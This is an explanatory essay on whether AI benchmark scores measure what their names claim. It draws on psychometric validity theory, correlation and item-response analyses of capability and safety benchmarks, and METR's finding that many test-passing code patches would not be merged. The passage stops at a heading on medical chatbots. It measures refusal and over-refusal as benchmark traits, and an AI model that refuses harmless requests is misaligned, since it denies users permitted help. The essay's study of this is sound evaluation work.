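A test can fail to measure an ability by covering too little of it. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model could do well on all of them and still make mistakes on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers. If the benchmark is meant to measure mathematical ability, it leaves part of that ability untested, and adding more AIME problems would not fix this.

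A test score can also depend on something other than the named ability. GLUE is a collection of English tasks presented by its makers as a test of general language understanding. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, point out that it also requires knowledge of the world. Such knowledge carries over less well between subjects than skill with English does, since knowing about medicine is little help with a passage about shipping. A model may therefore understand a sentence but fail for lack of a fact, and a higher score may come from knowing more facts rather than understanding English better.

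Tests for people have the same problem. Cronbach and Meehl mention a test of skill in interpreting data whose scores also depended strongly on test takers' habit of answering "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. Making a test broader often brings in other skills, so it is hard to avoid both failures at once. Bean and colleagues suggest testing those other skills separately and adjusting the main score.

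### Why passes cannot settle the label

Even a long record of passes fits more than one description of what a system can do. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s that this is a problem for all reasoning from past cases to new ones. Every emerald examined so far is green. Goodman called a thing "grue" if it is first examined before a certain future date and is green, or if it is not examined before that date and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is also grue. But if all emeralds are green, the first one examined after the date will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before the date can't show which description is right.

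The same applies to the rival labels in the legal example from Reynolds. If a model correctly answers 90% of questions that come with the relevant legal text, "legal reasoning" and "answering questions about supplied legal text" describe the result equally well. But only the first label gives a lawyer who supplies no text reason to expect a decent memo on current law.

Goodman explained why "grue" seems absurd, while a term like "legal reasoning" doesn't, by saying that some words are entrenched, meaning they have a long record of use in successful predictions. "Legal reasoning" has such a record for people. Lawyers usually learn to find and interpret the law in the same training, so skill at one is some evidence of skill at the other. A language model may have one skill without the other, so the record for people is weaker evidence about models.

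Reynolds recommends deliberately varying whatever might change the result, rather than relying on entrenchment alone to justify a prediction. For instance, an evaluator could give the model some questions without the text or ask it to choose between conflicting sources.

Cronbach and Meehl describe how a single new task can cast doubt on a label. An imaginary psychologist finds that scores for vocabulary, arithmetic, general knowledge and spotting similarities rise and fall together, and decides that intelligence is skill with words. Further evidence supports this, since people with low scores also express themselves badly and misread complicated directions. The psychologist then tries a block puzzle with mimed instructions and finds that scores on it are closely related to the others. The verbal label fitted every earlier result, but this one makes it doubtful because the puzzle uses no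 words.

### From a high score to "the system reasons"

The argument from a high score to a claim about reasoning has at least four premises:

1. Score: the system passes most items in a reasoning test.
2. Coverage: the items fairly represent the tasks that call for reasoning.
3. Dependence: a system can pass most of the items only by reasoning.
4. Transfer: the abilities that accompany reasoning in people also accompany it in the system.

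The conclusion is that the system reasons, in the sense that people have in mind when they say this of each other.

The score premise is the easiest to check, although faulty graders and exploits can undermine it. The coverage premise is much harder to support. Salaudeen and colleagues object that Olympiad problems mainly require mathematical problem-solving, while human reasoning also includes common sense, adapting to new situations and monitoring one's own thinking. A developer can answer this objection by claiming only that the system is good at mathematical reasoning. This narrower claim makes the coverage premise easier to defend, but not the other premises.

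The 16 models that Cheng and colleagues tested still solved an average of 70% of the new variants of AIME 2024 problems, so memory of the original answers cannot explain most of their success. This limits the usual objection to the dependence premise, which is that a system can pass by remembering answers. The models may have relied on familiar methods instead, and whether that counts as reasoning depends on the definition. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark makers to state what does not count, for example that repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

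Evaluators seldom discuss whether what an ability's name implies about people also holds for AI systems. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that people who hear that someone reasons well also expect other abilities, such as a good memory. Some studies suggest that language models can score extremely high on reasoning and very low on working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Describing such a model as good at reasoning could mislead people even if its reasoning score was accurate. A developer can reduce this risk by saying which of the usual expectations do not apply.

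These objections identify what an evaluator needs to establish in addition to the score, but none of them shows that a system cannot reason. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) recommends scepticism about claims of human-like reasoning, partly because the companies that promote these claims profit from them. The profit motive is a good reason to check a company's evidence, but it is not evidence about what the model can do.

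### Tests presented as general

The coverage premise is hardest to defend when a label is as broad as "language understanding". Raji and colleagues compare tests with such labels to a museum in a *Sesame Street* children's book about Grover. The museum supposedly contains everything in the whole wide world, but its rooms are arbitrary, including one for carrots and one called "The Tall Hall". A door marked "Everything Else" leads outside.

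GLUE's makers chose its tasks in a similarly haphazard way. They collected 30 proposals through an informal survey of colleagues, then dropped many for practical reasons, such as licensing problems, complicated formats or too little room for models to improve. The eight or nine remaining tasks did not systematically cover the skills that language understanding requires. Raji and colleagues note, for example, that none tested pragmatics, the way context affects what people mean.

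ImageNet's creators described its coverage of the visual world as the most comprehensive and diverse available. But 45% of the images in its 2011 version came from the United States, and about 1% each from China and India. Companies have drawn broad conclusions from such tests. In 2021, a Microsoft model scored above the human level on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and the company called this "an important milestone toward general AI".

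Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset, however large, can measure general ability. The main problem is that nobody has a complete list of the tasks that call for language understanding, so nobody can draw a random sample of them. The finite size of benchmarks alone does not establish the conclusion, because a firm can learn a lot about the 20,000 support requests it received last year from a random sample of 500.

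The main model designs ranked in the same order on ImageNet and the very different ImageNot, so ImageNet results also gave researchers some information about images outside its collection. That finding concerns which designs learn best and doesn't show that any of them had a general ability to see. Raji and colleagues accept that benchmarks are useful for well-defined practical tasks. For broader abilities, they suggest other methods, such as sets of items that each target a particular skill, tests designed to make a system fail, and close study of its errors.

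One reason for poor coverage is that researchers often build a test before defining what it should measure. In *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024) recommend that researchers first turn a loose idea into an explicit definition, as social scientists do. The definition depends on the test's purpose. Branford and Kraft give the example of mathematical ability. An engineer may be interested in it because an application has to be accurate, and a cognitive scientist because of how it compares with human thinking, so a test that suits the engineer could be useless to the scientist.

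### What 445 benchmark papers report

Bean and colleagues measured how common these problems are. They started with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Searching titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to discard off-topic papers, which left 522. Then 29 experts reviewed these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark, or substantially changed an old one, and tested language models on it.

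For each paper, an expert answered 21 questions about what the benchmark was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and the claims its makers based on it. A second reviewer sorted the answers into categories.

| What the papers reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A definition of what the benchmark measures | 78.2% |
| A contested definition | 47.8% of those with a definition |
| Items chosen only because they were readily available | 12.3% |
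| Items chosen partly for that reason | a further 27.0% |
| Complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

About 37% of all the papers used a contested definition, meaning one for a concept with many possible definitions or no clear one, such as a model's "harmlessness". Another 22% gave no definition, so roughly three in five lacked an agreed account of what they were measuring. Of the benchmarks, 39.3% relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means selecting readily available items.

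These percentages are approximate. When two experts independently reviewed the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

A benchmark can measure its construct well even if its paper gives no evidence that it does. Branford and Kraft cite the review in arguing that the lack of such evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless", but it only leaves readers without a reason to believe that those benchmarks are valid.

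Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations to benchmark makers:

1. Define the phenomenon, including what the definition leaves out, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure nothing else. For example, 21.1% of the benchmarks require answers in a specific format, which can itself be difficult for a model.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task, preferably by a method such as random sampling.
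4. Explain the weaknesses of any reused data, and compare results on the old and new versions.
5. Prepare for contamination by testing for it and keeping some items back.
6. Use statistical methods to compare models, and report the uncertainty in their scores.
7. Study the errors to see whether they come from a lack of the intended ability or from something else.
8. Justify construct validity by explaining how the definition led to the tasks and the scoring.

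Bean and colleagues apply this list to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems whose makers described it as useful for probing "informal reasoning". A model needs to read the question, work out the steps and do the arithmetic, so a wrong answer could reflect a failure at any of these. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression such as 12 × 7 + 3, which the grader would calculate, so that a slip in arithmetic would no longer look like a failure of reasoning. They judge GSM8K a generally valid measure of performance on school maths questions, but want its makers to explain more clearly how that performance relates to logical reasoning.

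### Four accounts of what would justify the label

Theorists have given at least four accounts of what would make a label such as "legal reasoning" correct, a question that advice on building better tests doesn't settle. A high score isn't enough under any of them. To compare them, we can ask what each would require of the model that correctly answered 90% of questions about supplied legal text.

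Kane argues that validity depends on how well evidence supports the argument from the score to the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues develop this approach for AI by setting out what evidence different claims need. If the claim is only that the model can answer more legal questions like those on the test, an evaluator mainly has to show that the items cover the relevant areas of law and that the result holds in other settings. If the claim is about legal reasoning, the evaluator also has to show that the score correlates with other measures of legal reasoning and not with measures of unrelated abilities.

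The main advantage of this approach is that a narrow claim can succeed even if a broad one fails. Freiesleben objects that the approach does little to define an ability like reasoning. Kane largely conceded the point, accepting that claims about theoretical constructs usually need a theory behind them. Salaudeen and colleagues also want such a theory for AI and say it is missing.

On Freiesleben's account, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in what Cronbach and Meehl call a "nomological network", a system of laws that connects constructs with one another and with things people can observe. He starts with the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human mental abilities, which relates reasoning to narrow tasks, such as continuing a sequence of numbers, and to other abilities. Researchers would test models on each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check whether that score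 correlates with other abilities as the theory predicts. For example, it should rise with working memory but have no relation to emotional intelligence.

Freiesleben accepts the obvious objection that this is a theory of people, and that researchers may have to revise it for language models. But he argues that starting from a human theory keeps "reasoning" close to what listeners take it to mean. A failed prediction is harder to deal with, because either the test or the theory could be wrong. He would usually suspect the test first.

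This freedom to revise could make a claim about reasoning impossible to refute, since its defenders could redefine "reasoning" after every bad result. To prevent this, Cronbach and Meehl require researchers to state their network clearly enough for others to reject it, and to give up their claim if negative results keep recurring.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) gives a simpler and stricter definition, under which a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. The 90% would therefore measure legal reasoning only if legal reasoning is something real in the model and produced the passes. Correlation is not enough under this definition. For example, a vocabulary test does not measure height, even though taller children tend to know more words.

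Freiesleben thinks this demands too much for language models. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave as if it did. Researchers who study how models work internally have mostly found mechanisms for narrow things, such as adding numbers or representing the Golden Gate Bridge. This is a reason to doubt claims that a test is valid, but it doesn't count against the definition of validity, because a model could have a mechanism for reasoning that nobody has found yet. If Borsboom and colleagues are right, many claims about reasoning in AI may be unproven without being false.

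A fourth view is that tests should be judged only by whether their scores predict something useful, without reference to constructs. The psychologist Anne Anastasi wrote that it was "pure speculation" to say that a test measured anything beyond the outcome used to check it. More recently, Lissitz and Samuelsen argued for judging tests by their intended uses. Salaudeen and colleagues explain that Olympiad scores that reliably predicted success at college linear algebra could be valid for that purpose even if nobody knew what ability they measured. A law firm that took this view would ask only whether scores on legal questions predict the quality of memos.

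That may be all that matters to a buyer with a fixed job in mind. It is less helpful for a general-purpose model, because people keep using the model for new tasks. Cronbach and Meehl make a similar point about counsellors, who need a general idea such as anxiety because they have to predict how people will behave in situations that no study has covered.

They also point out that a test can become more trustworthy than the standard first used to check it. People first trusted thermometers because their readings roughly matched how hot things felt. Thermometers then proved more consistent than touch, and physicists developed a theory that explained why they work. Someone who judged a thermometer only by how well it predicted the sense of touch would have to treat every disagreement as an error in the thermometer.

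A developer who says that a model reasons therefore needs more evidence than a buyer who wants a tool for one job. The network and causal accounts differ over what reasoning is, but they require some of the same evidence. As Freiesleben notes, if a real attribute causes the scores, it should produce systematic correlations between tests. On either account, the absence of such correlations would count against the developer's claim, though their presence would not prove that the attribute exists.

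## Checking by correlation what benchmarks measure

If two tests measure the same ability, systems that do well on one should tend to do well on the other. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske turned this idea into a way of checking construct validity. Researchers take several abilities, test each one by several methods, and look at how the scores correlate. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, take three checks from this framework:

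- Tests of the same ability should correlate strongly, even if they use different methods.
- Tests of the same ability should correlate more strongly than tests of different abilities.
- Tests of different abilities should not correlate strongly just because they use the same method.

Psychologists call agreement between tests of the same ability convergent validity, and they call the ability to tell different abilities apart discriminant validity.

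Suppose many models take four tests. Two test reasoning and two test knowledge, and each pair has one multiple-choice test and one written test. A correlation of 1 between two tests means that their scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that the scores are unrelated. The table gives three possible outcomes.

| Pair of tests | The names are right | Format dominates | One ability dominates |
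|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice reasoning and written reasoning | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning and multiple-choice knowledge | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Multiple-choice reasoning and written knowledge | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.80 |

If the benchmarks' names are accurate, the two reasoning tests correlate with each other and not much with the other tests. If scores depend mostly on format, a model's multiple-choice knowledge score predicts its multiple-choice reasoning score better than its score on the other reasoning test does. If scores depend mostly on a single ability, the two reasoning tests correlate at 0.80, but they correlate just as strongly with the knowledge tests, so the 0.80 doesn't show that they measure reasoning specifically. A developer who checked only whether the reasoning tests correlate with each other would miss this problem.

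### Fifty-six benchmarks and 53 models

Researchers traditionally compare a new test with one they already trust. Desai and colleagues point out that few if any AI benchmarks are trusted enough for this, so they compared whole groups of benchmarks. They labelled each benchmark by what its makers said it measured. Seventeen benchmarks got one of four capability labels, such as reasoning or knowledge, and 39 got one of seven safety labels, such as bias or refusal (declining harmful requests).

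They then ran 53 models on all of them and dropped eight benchmarks that could not rank the models reliably. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the median model. Scores on the other four depended too much on the format of the answer. For example, one reading test required single-word replies, but 52 of its 1,000 items needed a two-step route, such as "west north". Forty-seven models got all 52 wrong.

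The researchers calculated how similarly each pair of the remaining 48 benchmarks ranked the models. Capability benchmarks with the same label produced fairly consistent rankings, but safety benchmarks with the same label often did not. Many correlations were close to zero or negative for refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content. The average correlation between benchmarks with the same label was 0.29 higher for capabilities than for safety.

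However, the capability benchmarks failed the discriminant check. Except for summarization benchmarks, which were distinct from the rest, two capability benchmarks with the same label correlated no more strongly than two with different labels. This resembles the last column of the invented table. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour also correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with other kinds of safety benchmark, with a difference in average correlation of 0.04.

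These results also hold for newer models. When Desai and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 26 models released from October 2024 onwards, the gap between capability and safety benchmarks was 0.38, compared with 0.21 among older models.

### One trait or two

Rankings use only total scores. To use the individual answers as well, Desai and colleagues turned to item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item at the same time. Its basic formula is

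chance of a pass = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the item's discrimination, which is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance of passing the item. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73% when a is 1 and 95% when a is 3. Desai and colleagues used the simplest version, in which a is 1 for every item.

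They fitted the formula to each pair of benchmarks twice, once with a single θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each. They hid a fifth of the results and compared how well the two versions predicted them, using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen pass gets a higher predicted probability of passing than a randomly chosen fail. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. A much higher AUC with separate θs suggests that the benchmarks measure different things.

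| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from two traits |
|---|---|
| Two capability benchmarks with the same label | 0.012 |
| Two safety benchmarks with the same label | 0.032 |
| Two reasoning benchmarks | 0.016 |
| Two knowledge benchmarks | 0.002 |
| One reasoning and one knowledge benchmark | 0.011 |
| Two refusal benchmarks | 0.021 |
| Two over-refusal benchmarks | 0.010 |
| One refusal and one over-refusal benchmark | 0.062 |

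Using two traits instead of one helped less for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark than for two reasoning benchmarks. If the labels marked separate abilities, two traits should have helped more for the mixed pair. The differences are small, and the published margins of error account for the choice of items but not the choice of the 53 models. Still, the differences point the same way as the rankings.

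Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so models that do better on refusal benchmarks tend to do worse on over-refusal benchmarks. The version with one trait can't describe this pattern, because it assumes that more of the trait raises the score on both. Refusal and over-refusal therefore look like the clearest success for the labels, even if a single trait causes the pattern.

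Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, give a reason to suspect that refusal and over-refusal benchmarks measure a single trait. They collected answers from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks and used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain the correlations between scores. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, fell at one end of a factor the researchers call refusal strictness, and the over-refusal benchmark OR-Bench-Hard fell at the other. A strong negative correlation can mean that two tests measure the same thing in reverse. Reporting both scores is still useful because a buyer wants a model that refuses the right requests, not just many or few.

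### Why sound tests can disagree

Two tests with the same label may agree only weakly because their makers mean different things by it, even if both are well made. Among the benchmarks labelled "bias", FtDA rewards a model for treating groups differently when the context calls for it, while DecodingTrust-Fair has the model predict people's incomes and penalizes differences between groups in the predictions. A model whose answers didn't depend on race or gender would tend to do well on DecodingTrust-Fair and badly on FtDA. Both definitions of fairness have defenders, and a low correlation doesn't show which is right.

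Some useful scores also combine things that needn't correlate. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of five signs, and nobody would discard one for failing to correlate with the rest. Safety may be a composite of this kind. If so, the low correlations are an argument against a single safety score.

### Whether format drives the agreement

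The bias benchmarks provide good evidence that a benchmark's design affects its scores. If two benchmarks both measured gender bias, their gender questions should rank models similarly. But a benchmark's gender scores agreed much better with its own race scores than with another benchmark's gender scores. On average, the correlation was 0.72 higher between scores from the same benchmark about different groups than between scores from different benchmarks about the same group. A general tendency to stereotype could explain why one benchmark's race and gender scores agree, but it should make different benchmarks agree too.

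Desai and colleagues also used a regression to separate the effects of a shared label and a shared format among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal. They first distinguished three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model. The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared label. When they distinguished only two formats, graded by a model and not graded by a model, the coefficient for a shared format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for a shared label fell to −0.058.

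The second regression is weaker evidence than it looks because it can't reliably separate the effect of grading by a model from the effect of testing refusal. Every model-graded benchmark in this sample was a refusal benchmark, and only one refusal benchmark, SGBench-mcq, used another format. Using a different model to grade four of the benchmarks left the result unchanged, which rules out the quirks of one grader but doesn't separate the two effects.

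SGBench-mcq, a set of multiple-choice questions about refusal, is more informative. It ranked models more like other multiple-choice benchmarks than like other refusal benchmarks. The evidence is still mixed. Its rankings correlated at 0.50 with those from a set of law school admission questions, but using two traits for this pair improved predictions by 0.030, about as much as for two safety benchmarks with the same label. The best test would give the same models the same refusal questions in both formats.

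### A bias test that follows reasoning

BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, shows why a benchmark's name can mislead. Many of its questions deliberately omit the information needed to answer them. In one, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model has to pick who is strong. The options are John, Maria and "not answerable", and the last is correct because the passage doesn't indicate who is strong. A model may choose John because it associates strength with men, or because it reads carelessly and guesses.

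A biased model can score very well on such questions if it reliably detects that information is missing. Suppose model A has strong stereotypes but detects the missing information 98% of the time, and gives the stereotyped answer otherwise. Model B has no stereotypes but detects the missing information only 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the two people at random. A scores 98% and B scores 70%, and B gives the stereotyped answer more often, on 15% of questions against A's 2%. A's bias could still affect a story about two people at a gym, where nothing prompts it to reply "not answerable".

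The correlations fit this explanation. Desai and colleagues found that, ignoring sign, BBQ accuracy's average correlation was 0.15 higher with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). In the same check, OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, correlated much more strongly with benchmarks under its own label than with those under any of the three capability labels they tried, so the method doesn't group every safety benchmark with capability benchmarks.

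These results are good evidence that a rise in BBQ accuracy can come from better reasoning alone, but they don't show that BBQ is a pure reasoning test. Bias benchmarks agree so poorly with one another that BBQ could correlate better with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks without correlating strongly with either. BBQ may also follow general capability rather than reasoning in particular, since the reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were hard to tell apart.

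Companies use BBQ accuracy to report on bias. They reported it for three of the 11 recent model releases that Desai and colleagues examined, and for two of those, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was the only bias benchmark they reported. BBQ also has a bias score, which companies report less often.

### Separating the signals in one score

*BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, reached the same conclusion about BBQ with a different method. It uses a form of item response theory that rates each model on several abilities and estimates how strongly each question depends on each ability. Ai2 applied it to the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, without giving it information about what any benchmark was supposed to measure. Two main dimensions emerged each time, which Ai2 calls safety and general reasoning. BBQ depended much more on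 general reasoning than on safety.

Scores on WMDP, a test of dangerous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, were also correlated with general reasoning ability, but negatively, because Ai2 gave models credit for not giving the dangerous answer. Under this scoring, a model too weak to produce the answer gets the same credit as one that can produce it but refuses. A high score could therefore mean either that a model withholds dangerous knowledge or that it lacks it. The two cases need different safeguards, because the successor to a model that lacks the knowledge may have it.

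Other benchmarks mixed several signals. HarmBench asks models for harmful things such as phishing emails, but it also asks for copyrighted song lyrics, and scores on the lyrics questions correlated much less with the safety dimension. In WildJailbreak, scores on the harmful prompts correlated with safety, while scores on the harmless prompts, which test for over-refusal, correlated with general reasoning. Ai2 says such mixtures don't necessarily make a benchmark flawed. They do make the score harder to interpret, and reporting each group of questions separately would be an easy improvement.

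The names of the two dimensions may not describe what they measure. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) objects that when researchers name dimensions after an analysis has found them, the analysis does not test those names. Getting the same dimensions on every run shows that the pattern is stable, but not that "safety" is the right word for it. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) similarly found that one dimension was too few to explain HarmBench, but that the analysis could not show what the others represented.

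The number of dimensions also depends on which benchmarks are analyzed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used only safety benchmarks and found three factors: refusal strictness, truthfulness, and harm in context. A single factor explained 47% of the variation between models, and three explained 77%. Ai2's one safety dimension may therefore be adequate for separating safety from reasoning but still hide differences that matter to someone choosing a safe model.

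### One general ability, or models of different sizes

Scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks could correlate because both depend on a general ability, or because of which models the researchers chose. A sample that mixes large and small models can make the correlation stronger than it would be among models of similar ability, as with the rankings after equal preparation.

The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of general ability. The benchmarks failed to separate reasoning from knowledge in this group, but they might separate them better among models of similar size.

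Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size on the correlations between tasks. Across 4,395 open models and 19 BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the average rank correlation between tasks was 0.64, ranging from 0.11 for the least similar pair to 0.93 for two tasks that both involve looking up facts in a list. Kearns then predicted each score from the model's size and correlated the differences between the actual and predicted scores. The average fell to 0.48, so size explains some of the agreement between tasks, but most of it remains.

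Kearns also compared several statistical models of the scores. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared, and larger AI models scored higher on it. Kearns's preferred statistical model included the size of the AI models and assumed that scores follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly near the bottom and top of the scale and faster in between. It produced three smaller factors instead, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the general factor was an illusion created by size.

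The comparison doesn't support that conclusion well, because another version that used the S-shaped curve but left size out produced nearly the same split of 41%, 37% and 14%. The curve, not the adjustment for size, seems to have broken up the big factor. Kearns's version also predicted scores on unseen tasks better than a rival method for 12 of the 19 tasks, but the average improvement could easily be due to chance.

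Adjusting for size has a more basic problem. If larger models really are better at almost everything, removing the effect of size removes some of the ability that the benchmarks are supposed to measure. The adjustment helps show how models of the same size differ, but it can't show that the improvement across benchmarks as models get larger isn't real.

### When two checks disagree

Companies seldom publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used release dates instead. Zhu took results from a public leaderboard in July 2026 and asked whether four "economic" benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench 2.1, measure anything that academic benchmarks miss. The economic benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps. The main analysis used 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

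Scores on the benchmarks correlated even more strongly than scores on Kearns's tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. One factor accounted for 74.5% of the shared variation, and newer models scored higher on it. Adjusting for release date lowered the factor's share to 59.6%, but with so few configurations the drop could be due to chance.

Zhu then ran two checks, with thresholds chosen in advance. In the structural check, the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own after the adjustment for date. In the predictive check, Zhu predicted each economic benchmark's scores from the other 11. A simple average of those 11 explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but larger than chance would explain, so the average leaves out some information that helps predict the scores.

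The checks disagree partly because the structural one is stricter. It counts a factor only if the factor explains more variation than it would in random data of the same size. For the unadjusted scores, the second factor had to exceed 1.57, where 1 is the variation in a single benchmark, but it reached only 0.91. A weaker pattern can still improve predictions. Rules for counting factors also help explain why earlier studies disagree about how many abilities language models have. Zhu cites one study that found three and another that found eight.

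The predictive result held for two linear prediction methods but reversed for two based on decision trees, although the tree-based methods were less accurate overall. The three factors also improved predictions for the eight other benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so what the simple average misses isn't specific to economic work.

Because the general factor is strong, a buyer can use a model's average score as a good guide to its score on most of these benchmarks. Zhu recommends comparing models released at about the same time, because a ranking of models released far apart mostly reflects their release dates. It is still unclear whether the economic benchmarks deserve extra weight. When Zhu predicted one of them, the other three were among the predictors, so the check couldn't show what the four add as a group. A stricter test would leave out all four at once, and an even stricter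 one would compare their scores with results from actual professional work.

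## Whether scores predict results in real use

Benchmarks can agree with one another and still be a poor guide to actual work, because all of them are tests. External validity is the degree to which a test result holds for other tasks, users and conditions. At least five things can change between a benchmark and real use:

- Tasks: benchmark items are complete and easy to grade, while real requests often leave out information or change halfway through.
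- Users: an evaluator's prompt contains everything the model needs, but a real user may not know what to mention.
- Tools: a finished product surrounds the model with its own instructions, search and memory.
- Review: at work, a colleague or client decides whether the output is good enough, and may care about things that the grader ignores.
- Stakes: a wrong answer in a test costs nobody anything.

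These changes can make a score an inaccurate estimate of how often a system succeeds in real use. For example, a system that scores 60% may succeed on only 30% of real jobs. The changes can also make the ranking wrong, so that the system with the higher score is less useful.

A model's benchmark score can depend on how people access it. Evaluators usually test models through an API, the connection that programmers use, while the public mostly uses chat products. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same questions from nine benchmarks to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the API and the chat products. Scores averaged 3.4 points lower in the chat products. For GPT 5.4 Thinking the drop was 4.6 points, about as large as the average difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4 through the API.

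The rank correlation between API and chat results averaged 0.52, but it depended heavily on how far apart the systems' scores were. It was 0.96 on a knowledge benchmark where scores ran from about 12% to 63%, and 0.11 on MMLU, where all scores fell between about 92% and 96%, close enough that chance alone could reorder the systems.

The cause of the lower scores is unclear. Companies don't reveal whether their chat products and APIs run the same version of a model, and adding copies of the products' hidden instructions to the API prompts barely changed the gap in accuracy. Wang and colleagues also switched off memory and, where they could, web search, so even their chat results differ from what an ordinary user would get.

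### Code that passes the tests

SWE-bench Verified grades a patch by running tests. In a real project, a maintainer (a programmer responsible for the code) reads the patch and decides whether to merge it. In March 2026, METR published a study of how often maintainers would merge patches that pass the tests.

METR had four maintainers from three of the benchmark's 12 projects review 296 AI-written patches for 95 of its 500 items. The patches came from five models, the oldest dating from mid-2024 and the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most had passed the benchmark's tests, but METR included 31 that had failed. It also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before, and did not tell the maintainers where any patch came from.

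The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches. METR treats this as a measure of how strict and inconsistent reviewers are, so it divides the AI models' merge rates by 68%. Before this adjustment, the models' merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower than their test pass rate. After it, the gap was about 24 points. Maintainers would still have turned down roughly half of the patches that passed.

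The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 68% is based on only 47 human patches, so it has a margin of about ±13 points, which METR leaves out of its margins of error. The gap could therefore range from about 18 points, if the true rate is 55%, to about 30, if it is 81%. Maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would exaggerate the gap, but METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the AI patches.

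Maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting patches: the patch did not fix the issue, it broke other code, or the code was poor. In the first two cases, the benchmark's tests wrongly passed the patch. In the third, a patch can do exactly what the issue asks and still be too long-winded or ignore the project's conventions. Stricter tests of behaviour would therefore close only part of the gap.

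Models with similar test scores also differed in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 of the 95 items and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse. Opus 4 passed nine more items than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the share of its patches that maintainers would merge was little higher. Many of the additional patches that passed were badly written.

METR cautions that the study doesn't show the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each model got only one attempt, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. Better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. The models are now old, and METR found only weak evidence that the gap was growing over time. METR also says it is not claiming that benchmarks are useless for comparing models.

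A patch that isn't ready to merge can still save programmers time. In METR's *Research Update*, an earlier and much smaller study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two other projects. It passed the tests in 38% of runs, but none of the 15 patches METR reviewed was ready to merge. METR estimated that the four patches that had passed the tests would take an average of 26 minutes to repair, while the original programmers had taken an average of 1.3 hours to complete the tasks. That suggests a large time saving, but METR had also found that experienced developers worked more slowly with the AI tools of early 2025, even though leading models could already resolve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified at the time.

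### People using chatbots for medical decisions

Unlike programmers, who can judge the code they receive, people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms often can't judge the answer and may not know which symptoms matter.

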